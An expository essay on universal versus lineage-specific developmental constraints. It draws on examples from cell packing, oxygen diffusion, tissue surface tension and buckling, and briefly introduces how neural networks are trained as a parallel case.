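# Universal physical constraints and lineage-specific developmental constraints, in organisms and in trained neural networks

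## The distinction between universal and local constraints

In evolutionary biology, a constraint is anything that prevents organisms from taking certain forms or makes some forms more likely to arise than others. Some constraints apply more widely than others. The diffusion limit applies to all animals, because oxygen diffuses through tissue fast enough to keep cells alive only over short distances. A narrower constraint applies to mammals, almost all of which have seven neck vertebrae, including mice and giraffes. This limit comes from how mammalian embryos develop. No law of physics prevents an eighth vertebra, and the number varies among birds.

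Biologists call a constraint like the diffusion limit universal, and one like that on the mammalian neck local, or lineage-specific. A lineage is an ancestor and its line of descendants, so mammals form one and palms form another. An organism's genotype is the genes it carries, and its phenotype is all its observable features. Development, the process that turns a fertilised egg into an adult, leads from genotype to phenotype. Natural selection can act only on the phenotypes that development produces, however useful others might be.

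Biologists describe possible forms, including those that do not exist, using a morphospace, an abstract space in which each axis is a measurable feature and each point a possible form. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* gives a very simple example, with limb length on one axis and limb width on the other. Each animal is a point, a population is a cloud of points, and evolution is the movement of the cloud from one generation to the next. Real forms fill such spaces very unevenly. Cats cluster in one place and dogs in another, with open space between them. Ramsey and Villegas (2024) call this patchiness "evolutionary dappling" and argue that one of its causes is the channeling of development, meaning everything that drives development or holds it back. Some of the empty regions seem profitable, but the branches of the evolutionary tree do not reach them (Galis 2018,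 *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*).

### The 1985 definition

The standard definition of a developmental constraint comes from *Developmental Constraints and Evolution*, a 1985 review by John Maynard Smith and eight co-authors in the Quarterly Review of Biology. The review defines it as a bias on which variant phenotypes arise, or a limit on how far phenotypes can vary, caused by "the structure, character, composition, or dynamics of the developmental system".

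A bias is much weaker than a prohibition. Suppose that long limbs in the limb example are nearly always thick too, so the cloud of points stretches along a diagonal. Selection might favour long, thin limbs, but hardly any animals have them, so the population will move mostly along the diagonal, where most of the variation lies, even though no form is strictly impossible. A bias can also help a population adapt. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, argues that constraint and evolvability (the capacity to produce heritable, viable variation) are two aspects of one phenomenon, since both describe which variants turn up and how often.

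The definition also doesn't specify whether the missing forms would have been useful. Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), thinks that biologists on different sides of the debate have misunderstood each other on this point. Those who study adaptation usually mean a constraint on adaptation, which keeps an organism from reaching the best design. They look for one by calculating the optimum, such as the foraging behaviour that brings in the most energy, and checking whether the organism falls short of it. For example, a bird may pass over a rich food source because it can't tell it from a poor one by sight. If a trait is perfectly adapted, this method gives no reason to suspect a constraint. Developmental biologists more often mean a constraint on form, where embryos do not produce certain shapes, whether or not they would be useful. Biologists can notice this kind of constraint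 without calculating an optimum. Gilbert (2000) gives an example in *Developmental Constraints*, a section of his textbook. A vertebrate that needs a longer limb may evolve a longer humerus, the upper-arm bone, but no vertebrate has ever evolved two short ones joined end to end.

Biologists who otherwise disagree accept the 1985 definition, and some philosophers find this suspicious. Amundson complains that the review is "too cooperative" and gives readers no sense of why anyone would argue about the subject. *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints* (Menser, 2003) points out that convinced adaptationists and their fiercest critics start from the same definition, and attributes this to its breadth. The complaint is fair, because a definition that covers any bias of any strength cannot settle whether constraints matter much in evolution. But it does specify where to look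 for the cause, which is enough for sorting constraints into kinds.

Menser identifies four sources of constraint in the review. The first is materials and physical law. The second is the behaviour of complex systems, such as the oscillations and travelling waves that appear wherever many parts interact in the right way. The third is the dynamics of the genetic system, which make some mutations more likely than others. The fourth is the particular pathways by which one group of organisms develops. On his reading, all the universal constraints come from materials and physical law.

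The review's example of a universal constraint is the lever. A muscle pulls on a bone with force F at a distance a from the joint, and the far end of the bone, at a distance b from the joint, pushes on the world. Ignoring friction and the weight of the bone:

force at the far end = F × a/b

speed at the far end = (speed of the muscle's attachment) × b/a

When force is multiplied by speed, the lengths cancel. Doubling b doubles the speed of the foot or claw and halves its force, and reshaping the bone cannot increase both. A bigger muscle would, which is why the review's claim is limited to "uncompensated" changes in the shape of a skeleton. This trade-off does not depend on ancestry and applies to moles, horses and crowbars alike.

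The law of the lever also applies to a crowbar, which never had an embryo, so it seems odd to call it a developmental constraint. Gould and Lewontin (1979), who attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation, had put such limits in a separate category, architectural constraints. They used the example of a Tudor chapel's fan-vaulted ceiling, where the vaulting leaves a row of spaces that the builders filled with carved roses and portcullises. The spaces are a by-product of the vaulting, and it would be absurd to say that the ceiling exists to display the carvings. Maynard Smith et al. classed such limits as developmental, and Menser thinks they were right to, because physical processes do much to shape an embryo. That argument is stronger for a folding sheet of cells than for a finished bone, because the lever law limits what an adult skeleton can do however the skeleton formed.

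### Scope and bindingness

Maynard Smith and his co-authors treated "universal" and "local" as the ends of a continuum. A local constraint holds in some group of organisms, large or small, because of a feature of that group. They state in their abstract that the paper deals mainly with local constraints, and that evolution can usually break these, with varying difficulty.

A constraint's universality can therefore vary in scope, which is how many lineages it applies to, and in bindingness, which is how hard it is to break where it applies. Menser stresses in his discussion of the review that the two are logically independent. The law of the lever has both broad scope and high bindingness, since it applies to every skeleton and nothing breaks it.

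A trait can occur in every organism on Earth without being universal in the sense that matters most here, that of following from geometry, physics or the properties of all tissue. For example, amino acids, the units of proteins, come in mirror-image forms labelled L and D, and all existing species build their proteins from the L form. Yet both forms were present early in the history of life, and no known physical law rules out an organism that uses the D form. The most likely explanation is that early life came to use L and all its descendants inherited it. No one knows how hard this would be to reverse.

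The notochord is nearly the opposite case. It is a stiff rod along the back, found only in chordates, the group that includes vertebrates. It still works in adult amphioxus, a small fish-like animal, but is a vestige in adult vertebrates. The vertebrate embryo needs it for a short time because, as Gilbert explains, signals from the notochord set up the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Vertebrates have not lost the notochord because an embryo without one would fail long before adulthood. The constraint applies to only one group of animals, but it has held very firmly within that group.

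Galis gives a general reason why a constraint of this kind can last. Where many parts of an embryo interact at once, a mutation that disturbs the interaction almost always does damage in several places. Selection removes the animals that carry it, so the form stays the same for a very long time. Such cases do not fit the 1985 definition perfectly, because the variants do arise and selection then removes them. But the variants are harmful more because of interactions within the embryo than because of anything in the outside world, and most biologists who work on the question count these constraints as developmental.

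Palms have a constraint that is narrow and breakable. An oak has a cambium, a layer of dividing cells under the bark that thickens the trunk each year, so a slender sapling can end up holding a heavy, branching crown. Palms belong to the monocotyledons, the flowering plants that also include grasses and lilies, and almost none of these has a cambium. So a palm has to form a broad base as a seedling, before its trunk rises. The usual result is a column of roughly even width with a single tuft of leaves on top, although some palms do branch.

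It is disputed whether a constraint that has been broken still counts as a constraint. Menser reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes such exceptions as a sign that constraints of this kind are accidents of history that do little to limit selection. *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, a review centered on the number of finger and toe bones in reptiles, birds and mammals, lists both "constraint-breaking" and "universal constraints" among the concepts that cause problems. According to the 1985 paper, a bias can determine which path evolution takes even when it rules none out.

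A local constraint can strongly bias evolution without ruling any variant out. If a variant arises with probability p at each birth, and a population has N births per generation, the first such variant takes about 1/(N × p) generations to appear. With ten thousand births per generation and a probability of one in a million, that is a hundred generations, a short time on a geological scale. Only a strict prohibition makes p zero. If two variants would solve the same problem equally well, but development produces one a thousand times as often as the other, the common one will nearly always appear first and spread. After that, the rare one offers no further advantage. The lineage would then appear to have taken the same route again and again, even though the other was always possible. Exceptions to a local constraint are therefore to be expected, and their rarity roughly indicates how strong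 the constraint is.

### Sansom's objection

The discussion so far suggests that constraints explain why related species are alike, because the species share them, while selection explains why they differ, because it varies from place to place. Sansom (2009), in *The nature of developmental constraints and the difference-maker argument for externalism*, calls this the received view. People use it to argue for externalism, the position that the causes worth citing in evolution lie in the environment. If two species share all their constraints, something else must have made them different, and selection is the obvious candidate.

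Sansom rejects the premise that constraints are part of what species share. Populations can differ in their constraints as well as their surroundings, and the same selection pressure then affects them differently. Palms and oaks illustrate the argument, though they are more distantly related than the populations he has in mind. If both are under pressure to grow tall, the oak can thicken its trunk as it grows, but the palm has to start wide. It would be strange to explain this difference by selection alone, since both trees faced the same selection.

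He proposes a hierarchy of constraints in place of the received view. Some constraints depend on exactly where a population is in morphospace. These are local, but not all local constraints depend so closely on position. He places higher-order constraints above these, an idea he credits to the biologist H. F. Nijhout's work on the many-dimensional space of all possible trait values. A single palm population, for example, would be under several constraints at once, from the current girth of its stems to how monocotyledons grow to the mechanics of any tall column.

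His hierarchy concerns the scope of constraints, and he deliberately sets aside how strongly they bind. He also concedes that convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar forms, poses some threat to his argument, because selection seems to explain the similarity in those cases. He thinks such cases are fairly rare. Even if they are more common than he thinks, they count against the received view, because they also show that no fixed rule attributes similarity to constraint and difference to selection.

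### Three reasons for a shared trait

When several lineages share a trait, the similarity alone is weak evidence for any one cause. The same physics may act on all of them, selection may have favoured the same solution in each, or they may have inherited the trait from a common ancestor.

A physical law can limit which forms are possible, or it can determine which of the possible forms do well. Only the first counts as a universal constraint. The second works through selection, and the two are easy to confuse. Dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies because of the drag of water. Drag makes a blunt, boxy animal a slow swimmer, so selection favors more streamlined ones, but it does not stop an embryo from growing into that shape. With a lever, by contrast, no variant escapes the trade-off between force and speed, so the constraint is universal.

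Before co-writing the 1985 paper, Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment, retold by Amundson, to separate the effects of selection and development. One cluster of animals in morphospace, perhaps a species of fruit fly, would breed for many generations under as little selection as possible, with random mating, no competition, and chemicals to raise the mutation rate. Researchers would also record the embryos that died. If selection had cleared the empty regions around the cluster, the descendants should spread out and fill them smoothly. If development had kept those regions empty, the descendants should form clusters again, including a few small new ones that selection would normally have removed. Alberch expected the second result. Clusters would show that development limits the forms, but one would have to look at other lineages to tell whether the limit was due to physics or inherited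 from an ancestor of the flies.

The threefold division is older than the 1985 paper. In 1970 the German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher drew it as a triangle whose corners stood for a form's evolutionary history, its adaptation to a way of life, and the consequences of its materials and methods of construction, which he called the *bautechnisch* aspect. A trait could lie anywhere inside the triangle. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took their architectural constraints from the constructional corner. Gould returned to the scheme for decades, and in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002) he labelled the corners historical, functional and structural.

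Gould liked the inside of the triangle, where the causes mix. His example was *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail whose shell he studied in a 1989 paper that Menser discusses. Adult *Cerion* shells vary little in size, so a snail that grows larger whorls, the turns of the spiral, needs fewer of them to reach adult size and ends up with a squatter shell. Part of this is geometry. If each whorl adds a height h and the shell stops growing at a height H, it will have about H/h whorls, as would any coiled shell that stopped at a set size. But the set size is specific to *Cerion*, as is a pattern of growth in which the shell changes its proportions in three phases. Gould called the result a "jigsaw" constraint and held that both formal and historical factors contributed to it. Menser adds that selection, through predators or temperature, may keep the adult size within its narrow range. If so, all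 three corners of the triangle contribute to the snail's shape, and the question of whether the trait is universal or local has no single answer, though one can still ask it of each factor.

### The terms of training

The same question applies to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, of which a large network has many billions. People choose the architecture, which specifies how many parameters there are and how the calculation combines them with the input.

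Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network f with parameters θ, and N training examples that each pair an input x with a desired output y, the loss is usually an average:

L(θ) = (1/N) × the sum, over all examples, of the error between f(x; θ) and y

For a given architecture and dataset, every setting of the parameters has its own loss. One can picture the loss as a height and the parameters as a position on a map, though the map has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. This is the loss landscape. The optimizer is the rule that moves the parameters towards lower ground. The simplest one, gradient descent, repeats a single step:

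new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(old θ)

Here the gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, optimizers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, and many adjust the step separately for each parameter.

Chance enters training through the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end with different parameters. The training recipe is everything a person chooses for a run: the architecture, the optimizer, the data, the initialization method (how the starting values are drawn) and settings such as the learning rate.

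When trained networks share a property, does it come from the geometry of the loss, or from a particular architecture, optimizer, dataset or training setting? If it comes from one of those choices, how much would the choices have to change for the property to disappear?

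## Limits set by geometry and size

Some limits on living bodies can be derived with a few lines of algebra and no facts about a particular lineage. One is a limit on how cells can fit together in a sheet, and another is a limit on how thick tissue can grow before its middle runs out of oxygen.

### Why cells average six sides

An epithelium is a sheet of tightly joined cells, like those that cover the body and line its organs. Seen from above, each cell is a polygon. Three cells meet at nearly every corner, so the average number of sides must be close to six, however the cells came to be arranged. Hexagons are the most common shape, and biologists long took this as a sign that cells pack together like a honeycomb. Gibson, Patel and colleagues (2006) set out to test this idea in *The emergence of geometric order in proliferating metazoan epithelia*.

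The proof starts from Euler's formula, which holds for any closed surface without holes through it, such as a sphere. If the surface has V corners, E edges and F cells, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Now suppose that three edges meet at every corner. Each edge has two ends, so counting the ends gives 3V = 2E. Substituting V = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives E = 3F − 6. Each edge is a side of two cells, so the average number of sides per cell is

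2E/F = 6 − 12/F

On a closed, sphere-like surface where three faces meet at every corner, the average number of sides per face is 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of faces. This gives 4 for a cube and 5.988 for a surface of 1,000 cells. The total shortfall from six sides per face is always 12. Each pentagon is one side short, so a surface made only of pentagons and hexagons must have exactly twelve pentagons, as a classic football does.

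Morato, Andrés‐San Román and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Curvature, Geometry, and Topology Shapes Tissue Organisation*, examined cysts, hollow balls of cells grown from a line of dog kidney cells. Euler's formula requires the cells of an eight-cell cyst to average 4.5 sides. By their count, 40 combinations of polygons satisfy the formula, but every eight-cell cyst had four quadrilaterals and four pentagons, which the formula alone does not explain. For sixteen cells there are 619 possible combinations, yet eight of these accounted for 87.3% of the 48 cysts they studied. The common combinations had compact cells, with a large area for their perimeter.

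Unlike a sphere, a flat sheet has a border. An edge on the border belongs to only one cell, which slightly lowers the average number of sides per cell. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the error is less than 4% for a round patch of 200 cells and less than 0.4% for 30,000. *Boundary effects in biological planar networks* (2025) reports that in the flat blades of *Pyropia*, an edible red seaweed, inner cells average about six sides and cells on the margin about five. A young blade is a row of four to ten cells that average about four sides each, and the average rises towards six as the blade widens. If a strip only grew longer, its average would never get there, because the border would grow as fast as the number of cells.

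The average number of sides also depends on how many cells meet at each corner. If an average of z edges meet at each corner, a large flat sheet averages 2z/(z − 2) sides per cell, which is six when z is three and four when z is four, as on a chessboard. Corners where four cells meet are rare in most epithelia. Classen, Anderson and colleagues (2005), in *Hexagonal Packing of Drosophila Wing Epithelial Cells*, measured an average of only 5.55 sides in the developing wing of the fruit fly. One four-way corner in every eight would be enough to produce that average. Gibson and colleagues found an average of 5.93 in the same organ, but they scored the cells by eye and could not allow systematically for four-way corners, which may explain part of the difference.

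### How many of the cells are hexagons

Tiles can average exactly six sides without any of them being hexagons. Some tiled floors, for example, consist of equal numbers of octagons and squares, with three tiles meeting at every corner. Predicting how many cells will be hexagons therefore also requires knowing how the cells divide.

Gibson and colleagues worked this out for the fly's wing disc, a pouch of larval tissue that later becomes the wing. It grows from about 20 cells to about 50,000 in four days. Their films showed that the cells kept their neighbours, and that the two daughter cells shared a side after about 94% of divisions. Their model assumes that daughter cells always share a side, that all cells divide at roughly the same rate, and that no cell has fewer than four sides. It also assumes that each division cuts across two sides of the cell, never through a corner, and splits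 the old corners between the daughters at random.

Suppose a hexagon divides. The cut creates two new corners, which belong to both daughters, and each daughter also gets at least two of the six old ones. That leaves two old corners, and each goes to one daughter or the other as if by the toss of a coin. A daughter therefore has four sides with probability 1/4, five with probability 1/2 and six with probability 1/4. For a mother with i sides, the probability of a daughter with j sides is

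C(i − 4, j − 4) / 2^(i − 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Each division also gives two neighbouring cells an extra side, because each end of the cut adds a corner to the cell it meets. If N cells all divide, they add 2N sides in this way to a sheet that now has 2N cells, or one side per cell on average. The model simplifies this by giving every cell exactly one extra side. After a full round of division, the hexagon's daughters have five, six or seven sides, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

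The shares of the different polygons settle in fewer than eight rounds of the calculation, and reach the same values whether the sheet starts with all quadrilaterals, all hexagons or all nine-sided cells. Gibson and colleagues compared these values with the fly, the tail skin of frog tadpoles, and *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. The animal percentages below are calculated from their raw counts.

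| Sides | Model | Fruit fly (2,172 cells) | Frog (1,051 cells) | *Hydra* (602 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| 6 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 7 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The fit is impressive for a model with no adjustable parameters. The model is clearly wrong only about four-sided cells, mostly because it assumes that every cell gains exactly one side per round of division. The pattern also appears in plants and algae. An earlier study of cucumber skin found 47.4% hexagons, and *Cells tile a flat plane by controlling geometries during morphogenesis* reports that older *Pyropia* blades come close to the fly's distribution.

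Gibson and colleagues also tested the model by forcing small patches of cells to keep dividing among neighbours that had stopped. Cells lose sides when they divide and gain them when their neighbours divide, so these cells should end up with fewer sides than usual. Cells at the edges of the patches averaged 5.42 sides, compared with 5.94 in normal tissue, and three of the 24 patches contained triangular cells, which were absent from normal tissue.

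Other division rules change the distribution of cell shapes, but the average stays at six sides. If each cell divides between two randomly chosen non-adjacent sides, only 36.8% of cells become hexagons. Allowing triangular daughter cells lowers the share to 33.6%. If each cell instead divides its corners as evenly as possible between its daughters, all cells in the model eventually become hexagons.

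Biologists still disagree about which rule real tissues follow. In *Universal statistics of epithelial tissue topology*, Abdullah, Avraam and colleagues (2017) found that a cell's chance of dividing rises exponentially with its number of sides, whereas the 2006 model assumes that all cells divide at about the same rate. They argue that this rise produces the observed distribution, and that earlier models fail to predict it. But the correlation between sides and division is weak evidence for their explanation. *On the origins of the mitotic shift in proliferating cell layers* treats the correlation as the default expectation. Cells gain sides while they wait to divide, so a many-sided cell was probably about to divide anyway.

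Morato and colleagues slowed cell division in their cysts by reducing the serum. Cysts with the same number of cells still had a similar mix of polygons, so the researchers concluded that geometry matters more than proliferation. But time in the 2006 model is measured in rounds of division rather than hours, so slower division should make no difference in that model either.

The fly's wing is a clear exception to the distribution. Less than half its cells are hexagons in the larva, but Classen and colleagues found 78% in the pupa, just before each cell grows a hair. In between, the cells exchange neighbours, which the model assumes does not happen. The side shared by two cells shrinks until four cells meet at a point, and then a new side often grows between the other two cells, at right angles to the old one. This rearrangement depends on a set of proteins that also make all the hairs point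 the same way, and flies with mutations in one of the genes involved keep many more pentagons. *Coronin-1 promotes directional cell rearrangement in Drosophila wing epithelium* reports that reducing the activity of another gene also lowered the share of hexagons, from 75.6% to 57.8%. Evenly spaced hairs may help guide air over the wing in flight.

In each completed exchange, two cells lose a side and two others gain one, so the average number of sides per cell doesn't change. That average is six as long as three cells meet at each corner. It rises in the pupa, from 5.55 to 5.96, only because four-way corners disappear. The usual distribution of side numbers has wide scope, from seaweed to frogs, but low bindingness, since one tissue can depart from it within a few days.

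### The diffusion limit

A ball of tissue with no blood supply gets all its oxygen through its surface. The oxygen spreads inward by diffusion, the random motion of molecules, and the cells use it up on the way. Let C be the concentration at the surface, M the amount that each unit volume of tissue consumes per second, and D the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast oxygen spreads through the tissue. Once the concentrations have settled, the oxygen that crosses an imaginary sphere of radius r inside the ball must equal what the tissue within that sphere consumes:

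4πr² × D × dc/dr = (4/3)πr³ × M

So the concentration c changes with distance from the centre at the rate Mr/3D. Adding up these changes from the surface, at radius R, gives

c(r) = C − M(R² − r²)/6D

The ball is as large as it can be when the oxygen only just reaches the centre. Setting c to zero at r = 0 gives

R² = 6DC/M

*On the shape of the radiation survival curve in tumor spheroids* gives a typical D of 2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s for spheroids, which are small lab-grown balls of cancer cells. *Oxygen-enhanced assembloid-based vascularized intestinal-on-a-chip for radioprotective drug evaluation* simulates lab-grown gut tissue using 0.194 mol/m³ for C, the concentration in liquid exposed to air, and a maximum of 0.0021 mol/m³ per second for M. With these values, R² is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m², so R is about 1.05 millimetres.

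Tissue that consumes more oxygen has a smaller maximum size. *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue* puts the maximum diameter of a ball of such tissue at less than 0.6 millimetres under ordinary culture conditions, partly because the calculation requires oxygen to stay above a safe minimum, not just above zero. Raising the oxygen in the liquid fivefold increases the maximum to only about 1.3 millimetres, because R depends on the square root of C.

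*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Libby and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect in living clusters of "snowflake" yeast, whose cells stay attached after they divide. The researchers used a fluorescent marker to identify cells that were respiring, or using oxygen to release energy. Only cells near the surface were respiring, and they made up 28% of the cluster on average. Extra oxygen doubled that share to 56%.

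### How organisms get round it

Many organisms are more than a couple of millimetres thick. The equation rules this out only if the body is a ball, its cells need oxygen, and oxygen moves through it only by diffusion. If any of these assumptions is false, a larger body is possible, though D, C and M still set how far oxygen can diffuse through living tissue.

Oxygen diffusion limits how thick a flat body can be, but not its length or width. For a sheet with oxygen on both sides, the same reasoning gives a maximum half-thickness L, where L² = 2DC/M. With the values above, the sheet can be about 1.2 millimetres thick. Flatworms, which have no blood vessels, are mostly thin. According to Bozdag and colleagues, the first large multicellular organisms to spread across the oceans were also thin, measured millimetres to centimetres in size, and lived before circulatory systems evolved.

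Yeast can also do without oxygen. Over 145 days, Bozdag and colleagues selected daily for larger clusters. Clusters that could only ferment their food became 93% larger. Those that had to respire became 97% larger in plentiful oxygen, but not significantly larger when oxygen was at about a quarter of its present atmospheric level. However, fermentation yields much less energy from the same food, so it would be a poor solution for an active animal.

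Most large animals move oxygen faster than diffusion through tissue could, because diffusion time rises with the square of the distance. At the value of D used above, oxygen takes about four minutes to diffuse one millimetre and about eight years to diffuse a metre. A heart can pump blood a metre in seconds. The oxygen then diffuses through the walls of capillaries, the finest vessels, and across a small fraction of a millimetre to the cells. Insects rely mainly on air tubes that open at pores along the body and branch until their tips lie against the cells. Oxygen diffuses roughly ten thousand times faster through air than through water, and it travels most of the way in air, with only a short final stretch through tissue. Many insects also pump air through the larger tubes.

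Capillaries and air tubes shorten the distance oxygen must diffuse to reach a cell, but they don't change the law of diffusion. Tissue without such a supply is still limited in size. The middle of a large tumour spheroid dies for lack of oxygen, and *A method for estimating the oxygen consumption rate in multicellular tumour spheroids* bases its calculations on this dead core. Engineers who grow thick pieces of human tissue have to give them artificial supply networks.

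A universal law can therefore impose a limit on only some lineages. Diffusion limits how far a cell can be from its oxygen supply in every animal, but it limits body size only in organisms without a transport system. Whether a lineage has one depends on its history. Calling both limits "the diffusion limit" makes it easy to mistake the second for a law of physics.

Other supposedly physical limits need the same care. Gilbert lists diffusion, hydraulics and physical support among the physical constraints on animals, and says, for example, that no vertebrate could have wheels because blood cannot circulate to a rotating organ. But many bacteria swim by rotating their flagella, which are far too small to need a blood supply. A wheel of dead material, such as horn, would not need one either, although it is hard to see how an embryo would grow it. Physics makes it difficult to have a large, living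 wheel that depends on blood vessels, and the blood vessels are part of how vertebrates are built.

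## Tissue as a physical material

Physics can produce forms as well as rule them out. Embryonic tissue is soft, sticky and partly fluid, and it rounds up, flows and folds much as non-living matter with those properties would. If this behaviour gives an embryo some of its shape, distantly related lineages may resemble each other simply because their tissues are similar materials.

Newman and Comper (1990), in *'Generic' physical mechanisms of morphogenesis and pattern formation*, use "generic" for physical processes that act on living and non-living matter alike, such as surface tension and gravity. They reserve "genetic" for highly evolved molecular machinery, such as the motor proteins that carry material around a cell. Such machinery works only if several molecules have evolved to fit one another, whereas any drop of liquid has surface tension. Genetic mechanisms also tend to give precise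 results in a small region, while a generic effect can reshape a whole tissue.

Genes affect how sticky a cell is and whether it can crawl. Newman and Comper take these abilities for granted and argue that once cells are sticky and mobile, a clump will round up into a ball without further instruction.

The frog egg shows how closely the two kinds of mechanism can overlap. Soon after fertilisation, the egg's outer layer turns by 30° relative to the inside, and the direction of the turn determines which side of the embryo becomes the back. If ultraviolet light blocks this rotation, gravity can produce a suitable shift instead. But when researchers held the outer layer still in gelatin, the dense core turned by 30° anyway, against gravity. Microtubules, which are stiff protein filaments, lie in parallel where the outer layer and core slide past each other, and probably help to supply the force.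 Newman and Comper suggest that gravity originally turned the egg and that the microtubules evolved later because they were more dependable. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that both forces can turn an egg today.

### Sorting by adhesion

When biologists mix individual cells from two embryonic tissues, the cells gather into islands of their own kind and eventually separate completely, like oil and water. Often one tissue ends up wrapped around the other. Malcolm Steinberg explained this in the 1960s with the differential adhesion hypothesis, which holds that a tissue behaves like a liquid when its cells can slip past their neighbours, and that the mixture settles into the arrangement with the strongest overall adhesion.

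Suppose that it takes energy W_AA to pull apart a unit area of contact between cells of tissue A, W_BB for tissue B, and W_AB for a contact between the two. Pulling A cells apart creates two new surfaces, so each unit of free surface costs half of W_AA. This cost is the surface tension of A:

γ_A = W_AA/2

In the same way, γ_B = W_BB/2. The tension at the boundary between the tissues is

γ_AB = (W_AA + W_BB)/2 − W_AB

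If γ_AB is positive, a boundary between A and B adds energy, so the cells reduce its area by sorting. B spreads over the whole of A if covering A's surface lowers the total energy, which means γ_A > γ_B + γ_AB. Substituting the adhesion energies reduces this to W_AB > W_BB. So B surrounds A if B's cells stick to A more strongly than to one another, but not strongly enough for the tissues to mix. A must then be the more cohesive tissue, and B, which has the lower surface tension, ends up on the outside.

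Foty and colleagues tested this prediction in 1996, in *Surface tensions of embryonic tissues predict their mutual envelopment behavior*. They squeezed rounded clumps of chick tissue between two parallel plates. The force F on a plate, divided by the area of contact, equals the pressure inside the clump, and for a liquid that pressure depends on the surface tension and the curvature of the free surface:

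F/area = γ × (1/R₁ + 1/R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the surface's two radii of curvature at the waist of the flattened clump. γ can be calculated from the force and the clump's shape.

| Chick tissue | Surface tension (dynes per centimetre) |
|---|---|
| Limb bud mesoderm | 20.1 |
| Pigmented epithelium of the eye | 12.6 |
| Heart | 8.5 |
| Liver | 4.6 |
| Neural retina | 1.6 |

Each tissue in the table envelops the one above it, as the hypothesis predicts. Five tissues can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. A later thesis, *Measurement of Surface Tensions in Aggregated Cells of the Embryonic Chick*, measured four tissues, including heart, liver and neural retina, with a new apparatus, and its values agree closely with earlier ones.

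These experiments measured surface tension but not adhesion, so they support the comparison with liquids much more strongly than they support Steinberg's explanation that the tension comes from adhesion. Beneath its membrane, an animal cell has a cortex, a thin mesh of protein filaments that contracts and pulls the surface tight. Tension in the cortex could also make a clump of cells round up.

Krieg and co-workers distinguished between adhesion and cortical tension as explanations for cell sorting in zebrafish. *Adapting a Plant Tissue Model to Animal Development* describes how they measured adhesion between cells of the three layers of the early embryo: ectoderm, which forms the skin and nervous system; mesoderm, which forms muscle and blood; and endoderm, which forms the gut. Ectoderm cells stuck to one another least, so adhesion alone should have put them on the outside of a mixed clump,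 but they gathered in the middle. Differences in cortical tension could account for this, with tension highest where cells met the surrounding fluid. According to *Three Functions of Cadherins in Cell Adhesion*, the direct pull of adhesion seems negligible in this case. Cadherins, the proteins that hold many animal cells together, matter more for anchoring one cell's cortex to the next and sending signals that change it.

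Adhesion and cortical tension are hard to separate fully because each affects the other. *Coaction of intercellular adhesion and cortical tension specifies tissue surface tension* presents a model in which the ratio between them sets the tissue's surface tension, and which explains why Steinberg's simpler version succeeded in many experiments. *Jamming transitions in cancer* describes a disagreement that experiments could settle. If contractility produces the surface tension, relaxing the cortex should lower it. But if a relaxed cortex lets cells flatten against one another and enlarge their contacts, the tissue could become more cohesive.

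It is less clear how much any of this matters inside an embryo. Schötz, Burdine and colleagues found that zebrafish tissues separate like immiscible fluids in hanging drops of culture medium (*Quantitative differences in tissue surface tension influence zebrafish germ layer positioning*). But ectoderm lies on the outside of a real zebrafish embryo, whereas it was on the inside of Krieg's clumps. *Interstitial fluid osmolarity modulates the action of differential tissue surface tension* notes that nearly all the support for sorting by surface tension has come from cells and tissues in culture. It adds that work on frogs suggests cadherin differences sort cells in a dish but not in the embryo.

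Canty, Zarour and colleagues (2017) studied the boundary between ectoderm and mesoderm in frogs in *Sorting at embryonic boundaries requires high heterotypic interfacial tension*. Differences in adhesion or contractility had surprisingly little effect on how well the tissues separated. Ephrins and their receptors, proteins that make cells repel each other on contact, separated them very effectively. These proteins directly raise γ_AB, the tension at the interface between the two tissues. The physics of liquids still applies, but specific evolved molecules set the tension.

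### Buckling

A sheet that grows faster than the material beneath it becomes compressed. It stays flat while the compression is small, then buckles into folds whose spacing depends on the thickness and stiffness of the layers.

Take a thin sheet of thickness h and stiffness E₁ on a deep, softer layer of stiffness E₂. To form waves of wavelength λ, the compressive force on each unit of width must reach

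P = E₁h³k²/12 + E₂/(2k), where k = 2π/λ

The first term is the sheet's resistance to bending, which is greatest for short, tight waves. The other is the resistance of the material underneath, which long waves disturb to a greater depth. As growth continues, the force rises until it is just enough for the easiest wavelength, and the sheet buckles there. Finding the minimum of P gives

λ = 2πh × (E₁/3E₂)^(1/3)

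Doubling the thickness of the sheet doubles the distance between folds, while its stiffness would have to increase eightfold to have the same effect. No gene has to specify the number of folds.

This formula applies only if the sheet is much stiffer than the material below it, which is not true of the brain. The outer grey matter grows faster than the white matter inside, but the two are about equally stiff. Under compression, such a material forms rounded bulges separated by sharp creases, and the distance between creases is a few times the thickness of the grey layer. Andrews and Priya report in *The Mechanics of Building Functional Organs* (2024) that models produce brain-like folds only when the two layers have similar stiffness.

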